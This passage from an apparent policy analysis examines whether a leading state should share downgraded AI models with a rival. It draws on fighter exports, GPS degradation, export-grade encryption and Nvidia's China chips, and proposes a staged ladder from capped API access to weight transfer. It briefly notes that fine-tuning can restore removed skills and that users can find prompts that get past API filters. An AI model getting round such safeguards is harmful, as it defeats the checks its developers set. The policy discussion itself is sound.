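Neither the F-16/79 nor the F-20 found a buyer, and Northrop abandoned the F-20 in 1986 after spending about $1.2 billion. After Ronald Reagan relaxed the policy in 1981, Pakistan, South Korea and Venezuela soon ordered the full F-16. Singapore first chose the F-16/79 but switched to the full F-16 before delivery. Pakistan refused its first F-16s until the United States agreed to fit a better radar-warning receiver. The buyers could see the better aircraft in American and European service, and they had reason to expect a later president would sell it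 to them. A rival offered last year's AI model could likewise refuse it and wait for a better one.

### GPS and the fear of denial

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let civilians use a degraded signal. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the satellites broadcast slightly wrong timing data, which limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the error.

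Civilians also found a way to remove most of the error deliberately added to GPS. A receiver at a precisely surveyed point can compare its true position with the one GPS gives. The difference is the error, which is nearly the same for every receiver nearby, so a radio station can broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such stations for ships, so one part of the American government was paying to correct an error that another part had introduced. During the Gulf War, the Pentagon turned the degradation off because it was short of military receivers and many of its troops carried civilian ones.

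President Bill Clinton ended Selective Availability in May 2000. His administration said the military had shown it could deny GPS to an adversary in a particular region when necessary. The United States replaced a permanent downgrade for everyone with the power to cut off selected users.

That power worried other governments more than the inaccuracy had. The European Commission proposed its own system, Galileo, in 1999, and Jacques Chirac, the French president, warned in 2001 that without it Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States. European governments approved Galileo's development phase in March 2002, almost two years after the civilian signal had improved. They also wanted contracts for European industry and a service under civilian control.

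Improving a service does not remove a customer's motive to replace it if the supplier can still switch it off. China approved its BeiDou satellite navigation system in 1994. A retired Chinese colonel later blamed GPS disruption for missiles that went astray during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, and said the humiliation had persuaded China to build its own system. The crisis came too late to have started the programme, but it may have strengthened support for it. China also joined Europe's Galileo project in 2003, was excluded from the most sensitive work, and completed a global BeiDou network in 2020.

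### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s, American companies could freely export encryption software only if it was weak. Netscape therefore sold a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations.

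Foreigners could also get strong encryption elsewhere, because the mathematics was public. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as books, which American law allowed them to export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The United States dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

Software continued to support the weak export encryption. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker on the network could change a browser's request for strong encryption into a request for the old export version. Many servers still responded with a weak 512-bit export key, and faulty browsers accepted it. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing and read or alter the traffic. More than a third of secure websites were vulnerable, including the National Security Agency's.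 Two months later, the Logjam attack exploited a different kind of export key. After a week of preparation, its discoverers could break individual connections in about a minute.

The weakness had spread to American users because the home and export versions had to communicate with each other. A downgraded AI model would carry a similar risk if foreign ministries used it to write software or handle messages that the leader's own agencies later relied on.

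### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing power and one on how fast a chip exchanges data with others. Fast links make chips suitable for networking in data centres and supercomputers (Fortune, 2023). Because the restrictions covered only chips that exceeded both limits, Nvidia could comply by reducing either computing power or data speed. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, the modified A800 and H800 performed almost as well as the originals in real AI applications, and Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of them.

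| Chip | What Nvidia cut | How American policy followed |
|---|---|---|
| A800, on sale from November 2022 | The link, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second | Controlled from late 2023 |
| H800, on sale from 2023 | The link, to about 300 or 400 gigabytes a second, depending on the account | Controlled from late 2023 |
| H20, announced in November 2023 | Computing power, to less than a sixth of the H100's | Licence required in April 2025; sales approved in August for a 15% share |
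| H200, approved in December 2025 | Nothing | Case-by-case licences from January 2026, with a 25% charge |

Data Center Dynamics, citing Reuters, gave the lower figure for the H800's link, while the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the higher one. Nvidia declined to disclose exactly how the H800 differs from the H100.

Skilled buyers can work around a slow link between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. According to its technical report, engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units in each chip for moving data while the others calculated. This left fewer units for calculation, but V3 became the base for R1.

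The 2023 rule replaced link speed with total processing performance and a measure of how densely a chip packed that performance. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. By Nvidia's published figures, the H100 scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 and the H20 scores 296 × 8 ≈ 2,370, just under one of the rule's thresholds of 2,400.

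This time the downgrade did reduce performance, but much more for training models than for running them. A chip has to read a model's weights from memory to generate each token, so memory speed often limits how fast the model runs. The H20 reads about 4 terabytes a second and the H100 about 3.35. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that one of the new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100. The export rule was written to slow training, but it left China with a good chip for running models. This later became more useful for training too, because reinforcement learning depends on a model generating many answers.

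### From degraded chips to the H200

In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* describes this as the first time under the export controls that Chinese customers could buy unmodified chips from Nvidia's Hopper family, which includes the H100. Until then, the best chip China could legally buy was the H20, which had been deliberately weakened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

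The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that sales won't delay American orders, that shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of those to American customers, and that the buyer will screen remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Nvidia had designed earlier chips to fit the rules, but this time the government set its limits just above the specifications of a chip already on sale, AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900.

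The chips go from Taiwan to the United States for testing, and the US government collects 25% of their value as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains why the tariff is legally doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control law forbids fees connected with licence applications. The companies most affected have little reason to sue, because the government could respond by refusing the licences. The arrangement also gives the US government a financial interest in continuing sales that it controls for security reasons.

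Officials justified the sale partly by its influence on the market. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler predicted that the sale would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But in January 2026, a House committee sought tighter control, backing a bill that would let Congress review AI chip exports as it reviews arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

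### Beijing limits its own companies

By the time the United States offered better chips, China was discouraging companies from buying them. After the H20's approval in August 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China. In September, the competition regulator announced that Nvidia had broken conditions it accepted in 2020. The Congressional Research Service suggested in 2025 that China might be pressing for more advanced chips. If so, China was using the same tactic that had worked for buyers of the F-16.

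If Beijing had mainly been bargaining for a better product, it should have welcomed the H200, which was about six times as powerful. But an American official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Washington then licensed more buyers, yet deliveries were still negligible in July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

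That month Beijing made limited exceptions. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy small numbers of the chips. ByteDance and DeepSeek also heard that approvals were coming, but companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. Analysts saw this as a way to relieve a shortage of training chips while domestic manufacturers caught up. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

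Beijing seems to have wanted enough American chips to relieve the shortage, but not so many that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers lost their customers. China has had a national plan to build a leading chip industry since 2014, so American restrictions didn't create that aim, but repeated changes in American rules gave Chinese buyers another reason to support it.

Sales to China rose briefly in the autumn. In late August, Nvidia had forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue from them* (Stan, 2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips there in its third quarter, or about 96,000 chips at the earlier price of $25,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company said on 17 November it was no longer shipping them.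 Nvidia also left them out of its next forecast.

The reason for the halt is unclear. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Beijing had been refusing most deliveries. Jensen Huang, who had championed sales to China, had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive five days before the halt, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. On 16 November, Washington had also issued its rule against Chinese companies using American chips abroad. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that the rule tightened licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion.

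Technopolis News cites a bank's forecast that this rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue over the next year. Four quarters of H200 sales at the autumn rate would have brought in $9.6 billion. Chinese companies evidently had other ways to use American chips, including some better than the H200. Leading Chinese models show signs of having been trained on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which China can't legally buy. The licensed H200 therefore competed with rented and smuggled hardware as well as Huawei's chips.

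Estimates of how much influence Nvidia kept in China also differ. Huang said its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. But AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Nvidia still made 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Reuters also found more than $3 billion of Chinese projects, some only planned, that were designed around Nvidia's restricted processors. Years of selling downgraded chips had left many engineers and data centres dependent on Nvidia, but had not persuaded the Chinese government to accept that dependence.

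### Kimi K3 as the floor

For a lagged-generation offer to China, f is the best Chinese model. In SCSP's October comparison on Epoch AI's index, that was Kimi K3, which scored 158, while the best model anyone could buy, Claude Fable 5, scored 163. An American model would have had to score between the two to improve on K3 and still lag behind Fable 5.

SCSP's figures also allow a rough estimate of the gap in months. SCSP scored the best American model at about 142 in January 2025, and Fable 5 scored 21 points higher when it was released 17 months later, in June 2026. At that rate, a five-point gain takes about four months, so American models passed K3's level around February. A model at that level was five to six months old by late July, when Moonshot released K3's weights, and anything older would have been no improvement on K3. This estimate could be wrong by a month or two, because the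 January 2025 figure is approximate and companies don't improve their models at a steady rate. American companies have also released stronger models since.

The floor varies by skill. In *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, Govrin reports that K3 ranked slightly above Fable 5 on a leaderboard for designing web pages and beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests of coding and longer tasks. This is weak evidence, because Govrin runs a software company and wrote this as an opinion piece. If the results are right, Opus 4.8, the obvious older-generation model to offer that summer, was already below the floor for some of the work a ministry would want.

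If the leader offers weights, each month the rival gains shortens the lead by a month, as in the earlier worked example. With a gap of four months, a two-month-old model would advance the rival by only two months. Even the newest model would advance it by only four, eliminating the lead.

With a gap of two years, the leader could hand over a year-old model and still be a year ahead. The rival would gain a year of progress and might make substantial concessions to get it. But the leader would lose half its lead, and the rival might get some abilities a year early, such as finding flaws in important software. As in Stafford and Trager's model, a leader so far ahead may also see no need to make concessions, so the most promising gap is somewhere between a small one and one this large.

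Unauthorised access further raises the minimum quality a downgraded export needs to attract users. Official access to an older Claude model would compete with illicit access to its successor through resellers, much as the H200 competed with rented Blackwells. A leader would have to shut off the illicit access first or offer something it lacks, such as reliable service at scale.

K3 sets nearly the same floor for any third country with enough chips to run it. If Beijing stops its companies from publishing their best models, that floor will stop rising. China's own floor will keep rising, but in private, so the leader could easily offer Beijing a model China doesn't need.

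### A Chinese model as a reference line

In July 2026, the Washington Post reported that American officials and AI companies were discussing whether to use the abilities of leading Chinese open models as a reference point for releasing American ones. An American model no more capable than those Chinese models might get a simpler release process. According to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, the account rests on one anonymous source, with no published draft or White House confirmation. Some people retold it as a ban on American open models that surpass Chinese ones, but the evidence doesn't support that version.

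The idea resembles an existing export rule. The Commerce Department reviews licence applications for certain supercomputing and chipmaking items case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job. When the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere, blocking the sale loses the seller money and provides little protection.

A reference line for models would be harder to apply. Officials would have to choose between an overall index and tests of particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. A model that only matches a Chinese one could still add risk if it were cheaper or easier to use. The line would also move with each Chinese release. K3's weights, for example, came out two weeks after the report. If distillation helped a Chinese developer improve its model, that copying would also loosen the American rule.

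For sharing with China, such a line would mark where the leader gives up almost nothing by making an offer, but Beijing also has almost no use for it. The line would be more useful for deciding what to offer third countries that prefer an American model to an equally good Chinese one.

### Older models and models with skills removed

A leader can downgrade what it offers by choosing an older model or by removing particular skills from a newer one. In the earlier cases, buyers could undo some kinds of downgrade much more easily than others.

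| Downgrade | Could the buyer or an outsider undo it? |
|---|---|
| F-16/79's older engine | Not practically, so buyers refused the aircraft |
| Degraded GPS signal | Yes, with corrections from a surveyed station |
| 40-bit encryption | Yes, by installing stronger software; attackers could also break it |
| H800's slower link | Partly, with better software |
| H20's lower computing power | Partly, by buying more chips |
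| An older model's weights | Slowly, through the buyer's own research and training |
| A newer model's weights with skills removed | Often quickly, by fine-tuning or supplying the missing knowledge |
| A newer model with skills blocked, through an API | Only by getting around filters that the leader can repair |

An older model is weaker because it predates the work that produced its successor, and the buyer would need much of the effort of a frontier programme to make up the difference. Removing skills from a newer model leaves most of that work in its weights, and the earlier experiments showed that a little fine-tuning can restore the missing skills, at least in small models.

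When transferring weights, it is therefore safer for the leader to share an older model than a newer one with chosen skills blocked. Through an API, the leader can offer its newest model with those skills blocked, because the recipient can't alter the weights. The recipient can still look for prompts that get past the block, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, but the leader can respond with a new classifier.

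Sharing an older model is an imprecise way to limit risk, however. Older models are worse at translation and medicine as well as at cyberattacks, and they keep whatever dangerous skills they already had. They also have weaker safeguards, and attackers have had longer to study them. If the leader stops maintaining the shared model, the model's faults will remain in the recipient's ministries, just as export-grade encryption remained on web servers for 15 years after the rules requiring it ended.

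## Moving in stages from API access to weight transfer

A leading state could first give a rival capped API access, watch how it behaves, and then move to hosted deployment and finally to transferring the weights. Social scientists have studied this kind of gradual trust-building since the 1960s, mostly with mathematical games and student volunteers. Their results support starting cautiously but offer much less support for ending with a weight transfer.

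### Why small steps can build trust

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the basic idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each agree to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Whoever pays first risks the other not paying. If they split the sum into many small payments and take turns, each risks only one payment at a time, and cheating ends the series.

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a staged approach to easing Cold War tensions, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT). Matthew Bunn's *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023) summarises its rules. One state announces a new policy and takes a conciliatory step without waiting for a deal. The step should be large enough for the adversary to notice but too small to endanger the state taking it. The state invites a response but doesn't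 demand a particular one, because a suspicious adversary would probably think any specific demand excessive. If the adversary responds, the next step can be larger. If it doesn't, the state continues with small steps for a while. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that each step should be reversible. A state can withdraw capped API access, but it can't undo a weight transfer.

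Small steps can also expose a bad partner. The economist Joel Watson points out that a partner with nothing to gain from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are low. But a step can be too small to be informative, because a hostile state will also make a gesture that risks almost nothing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) showed that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

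### When an untrustworthy rival betrays early

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a game in which one player sets the stakes each period and the other cooperates or betrays. In a simplified version with invented numbers, each year the leader sets stakes S of up to 10. If the rival cooperates, both states gain S. If the rival betrays, the leader loses 5S and the relationship ends. A trustworthy rival would gain 4S from betrayal, and an untrustworthy one 10S. The leader thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is trustworthy. Both states value a gain next year at 80% of the same gain now.

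At steady stakes, permanent cooperation is worth

S × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5S

A trustworthy rival therefore keeps cooperating, while an untrustworthy one will betray at some point. If next year's stakes are S′, it can take 10S now, or take S now and 10S′ next year. It betrays now if

10S > S + 0.8 × 10S′, which gives S′ < 1.125S

The untrustworthy rival has no reason to delay betrayal if the stakes rise by less than 12.5% a year, but if they rise faster, it cooperates until they stop rising. More generally, for a rival that gains x times the stakes from betrayal and values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, the threshold is an annual growth factor of (x − 1) / (δx).

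| The leader's plan | What an untrustworthy rival does | The leader's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of 10 from the start | Betrays in the first year | −10 |
| Stakes of 1 for a year, then 10 | Cooperates for a year, then betrays | −7 |
| Stakes of 1, rising by 12% a year | Betrays in the first year, at low stakes | +0.6 |

Only the slow plan is worthwhile, and it takes 21 years to reach full stakes. Raising the stakes monthly wouldn't shorten it much, because the rival decides whether to delay betrayal by weighing the yearly rise in the stakes against its impatience. A more patient rival is even harder to expose. If it valued next year's gains at 95% of this year's and gained 30 times the stakes from betrayal, it would delay betrayal as long as the stakes rose by more than about 2% a year.

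The slow plan also has a flaw. Once the rival has cooperated for a year, the leader concludes that it is trustworthy and wants to jump straight to full stakes. An untrustworthy rival that expects the jump will cooperate for that year too. Hua and Watson look for schedules that the leader would never want to change. In their model, rivals differ in how much they would gain from betrayal, and those who would gain most betray first. Some untrustworthy rivals remain until late in the process, so the leader still has reason to go slowly. A trustworthy rival eventually reaches full cooperation, however unlikely the leader thought this at the start. Watson's earlier *Starting Small and Commitment* reached a similarly hopeful result for two partners who doubt each other.

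### Rising stakes in the laboratory

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested rising stakes on 110 students at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 two-stage games, each with a different partner. In each stage, a player could take some points or give the partner three times as many. Each player earned more by taking, but both earned more if both gave than if both took. The points a player could take added up to 10 over the two stages, and a computer randomly chose how to divide them between the stages.

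| Share of the stakes in the second stage | Students who cooperated in the first stage | Students who cooperated in the second stage | Average points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

A pair could earn between 20 and 60 points. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that pairs earned the most when the second stage was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. When the second stage was worth nine times as much, most students cooperated in the first stage but hardly any did in the second. In 232 games with points at stake in both stages, both players cooperated in the first stage, but both cooperated again in only 26 of those games (11%).

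Those students knew that the second stage was the last. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, ran open-ended games with 684 students, in which each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. In one version, players could offer a partner low, medium or high trust, and in the other only high trust or none. Small steps helped when distrust was severe. When three of every eight partners were computers that always cheated and the return on trust was low, players achieved 13% of the possible gains with small steps and 1% without. In the least risky version, they achieved 33% with small steps and 46% without, because cautious players spent too long testing partners they could have trusted. A leader might therefore share AI in stages with a rival but skip most of the stages with an ally.

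Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, nearly all students. "Benign" players earned most when both players cooperated, and "hostile" players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Each player knew only the odds that the other was benign. They played two rounds, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as high. When the first-round stakes were lowest, cooperation was weak evidence that a player was benign, since hostile players made more than 40% of the cooperative moves. When the stakes were highest, hostile players made only about 15% of them, but many benign players were also too afraid to cooperate. Benign pairs therefore did best after a first round with moderate stakes.

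However, trust was harder to build than Kydd's model predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even after first rounds with moderate stakes. Governments can talk to and inspect each other, which the students couldn't, but they have far more to lose than the dollar or so that the students risked per game.

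### The thaw of 1963

The best-known real test of Osgood's idea began on 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same. The Soviet Union printed his speech in full, stopped jamming the Voice of America so that its citizens could hear the speech, and paused its own tests. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. Talks on a test ban opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty 21 days later. In the following months, Washington and Moscow each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, without detailed negotiation or verification.

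Bunn credits Kennedy's initiative, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had other reasons to want a treaty. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, thought Khrushchev was mainly concerned with his struggle against China for leadership of the communist movement, and wanted to isolate China as the one country that refused to sign. Harriman wrote this in a telegram to Washington on 18 July, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The National Security Archive (2003) also stresses public fear of fallout. The treaty required little of Moscow. According to ADST (2016), which records the recollections of American diplomats, Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, an option the West had long favoured.

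These explanations are compatible, since a leader who already wanted a treaty may still have needed a sign that the other side was serious. One case can't show how much the gesture contributed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes an earlier exchange of restraint, an informal moratorium on nuclear tests, which collapsed when Moscow resumed testing in September 1961. The thaw of 1963 slowed within months. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied it at the time, blamed inflated public hopes, West German objections and an approaching American election.

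In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union each limited their own activities and gave the other no new capability. Other countries could detect atmospheric nuclear tests from far away, and Kennedy could have resumed US tests. A weight transfer, by contrast, gives the recipient a new capability. Other countries cannot detect from far away how the recipient uses the weights, and the sender cannot take them back.

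### A six-step ladder

The ladder below is an illustration. At the fourth step, the leader, the recipient and a neutral state would share control of the keys, and renewing permission to run the model would require any two of them to agree. The leader could then cut off the recipient only if the neutral state also refused to renew.

| Step | What the recipient gives | What the leader can check | What stops the process | What the leader can take back |
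|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capped API use on known accounts | Action against resellers of illicit access | Covert traffic on American companies' systems | Covert traffic that stays high after six months | The service, but not saved answers |
| 2. Wider API use, including programming agents | Safety-test results for its best models before release | The same models, by testing them after release | Hidden or false results | The service, but not skills the rival has distilled |
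| 3. An older model, hosted under the leader's keys | A list of its large data centres, and access for inspectors | Chips and electricity use at the listed sites | An unlisted site, or a missing server | The service within about an hour, but not weights the rival has extracted |
| 4. The same model, hosted under shared keys | A limit on the size of its training runs | Training at the listed sites | A run above the limit | The service, if the neutral state agrees |
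| 5. Weights of an old model | A longer training limit, and a promise not to pass the weights on | Training at the listed sites, and any marked copies that turn up elsewhere | A copy in a third country, or a run above the limit | Future versions only |
| 6. Weights of a recent model | An end to its own frontier training | Training at the listed sites, but not at secret ones | Renewed frontier training | Future versions only |

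The recipient also concedes more at each step, so the leader has to earn its trust. By the fifth step, the recipient has opened its data centres and limited its training, and the leader could keep the benefit of those concessions without ever delivering the recent model. Shared keys give the recipient some protection against a sudden cut-off, but the recipient can't use them to make the leader take the next step.

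### Where the ladder could fail

The last step, transferring the newest weights, would help the rival much more than any earlier step. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead. By breaking the rules, the rival might gain half a month of progress from capped API use and one month from wider use. If it extracted the weights of a hosted model four months behind the leader's newest, it would gain three months. Openly receiving weights six months behind the newest would advance it by only one month, so the fifth step is less risky than the third, although it sounds more generous. Receiving the newest weights would advance it by seven months, more than twice the largest earlier gain.

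In the simplified game, an untrustworthy rival waits if the stakes rise by more than 12.5% a year. Pairs of players in Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment did worse once the second stage was worth much more than twice the first. A hostile but patient government would therefore behave well for years to obtain the recent model. Its incentive to wait would be stronger than in the game, where betrayal ends the relationship, because it would keep the weights after betraying.

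Good behaviour on the early steps may also reveal little about the rival's intentions. An API user obeys the rules partly because the supplier can see violations and close the account, but neither is true of someone who holds the weights. Suppose the leader again puts the chance of a trustworthy rival at 40%. A trustworthy rival would get through a year of API use without a serious violation 95% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 90% of the time. After a clean year, the chance that the rival is trustworthy is

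0.4 × 0.95 / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 41%

The year of testing has raised the probability that the rival is trustworthy by one percentage point. If only half of untrustworthy rivals could get through the year, the probability would rise to 56%. The concessions in the table are therefore better tests than the API's terms of use, because a hostile government would have more to lose by opening its data centres. The people involved may also change. A trade ministry might obey every rule of an API contract but have little say over an army that later obtained the weights. India carried out its nuclear test eighteen years after Canada agreed to supply it with the CIRUS reactor.

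Rapid progress in AI could upset the schedule too. If each step lasts a year, the rival receives a recent model after five years at the earliest. Suppose that each year there is a 25% chance that one state gains a decisive advantage and the relationship stops mattering. Both states would then value next year's cooperation at 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of this year's, and steady cooperation would be worth 2.5S instead of 5S. The rival that gained 4S from betrayal was trustworthy before but would now betray, so the leader would find fewer rivals it could trust. The rival that gained 10S would now betray early unless the stakes rose by more than 50% a year, so the leader could climb faster without giving that rival a reason to wait.

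A predictable deadline would be worse for building trust than a random one. Kartal and colleagues explain that partners generally can't build trust gradually in a game with a known end, because they have less future cooperation to lose with every round. If both governments expected AI to take over most AI research in a particular year, each would expect the other to betray it shortly before then.

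The stakes also rise if the leader stays on one step but keeps updating the model. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, the newest model after two years could complete tasks about 58 times as long as the newest model could at the start. Task length isn't the same as value to a rival, but the temptation to abuse access to the newest model probably grows much faster than 12.5% a year. Holding the recipient at a fixed level of capability would slow this growth, but the recipient would see the offer as getting worse every year.

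### Changing the order, the price or the last step

The leader could start by transferring old weights instead of offering API access. If it had a seven-month lead, it could first transfer a model seven months behind its newest, then one six months behind, then five. This would test how the rival handles weights, which API access can't do, though the leader probably still couldn't detect military use inside the rival's own networks. These models would barely improve on China's own, so this approach is better suited to countries further behind the frontier.

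Larger concessions from the recipient could balance the risk. For example, the recipient could place a deposit with a neutral bank and lose it if it broke the agreement. At full stakes in the game, an untrustworthy rival gains 100 from betrayal and 50 from continued cooperation, so a deposit of more than 50 would deter betrayal if the leader were sure to catch it. If the chance of being caught were one in four, the deposit would have to be at least 200. Deposits therefore work best for API access and hosting, where the leader is more likely to detect betrayal, and worst for weight transfer.

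Openness about its own programme may be the most valuable concession a rival could make. If inspections let the leader cut its reserve from three months to two, its safety margin would grow by a month, enough to offset an offer that leaked a month of progress. The rival could later expel the inspectors, but the leader would know at once.

The leader could also announce that it will never go beyond hosting. In the game, an untrustworthy rival that expects steady stakes betrays in the first year, because it gets 10S by betraying now and only 9S by waiting. A permanent limit therefore removes a patient rival's reason to wait. But the leader might not notice if the rival secretly extracted the weights, so it would still need to host an older model, and the rival would probably keep its own programme going.

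A rival would find it hard to believe that a limit on access was permanent, because a later president could relax it, as Reagan did with the policy on fighter exports. The rival might therefore behave well at the hosting stage and wait to be offered more access.
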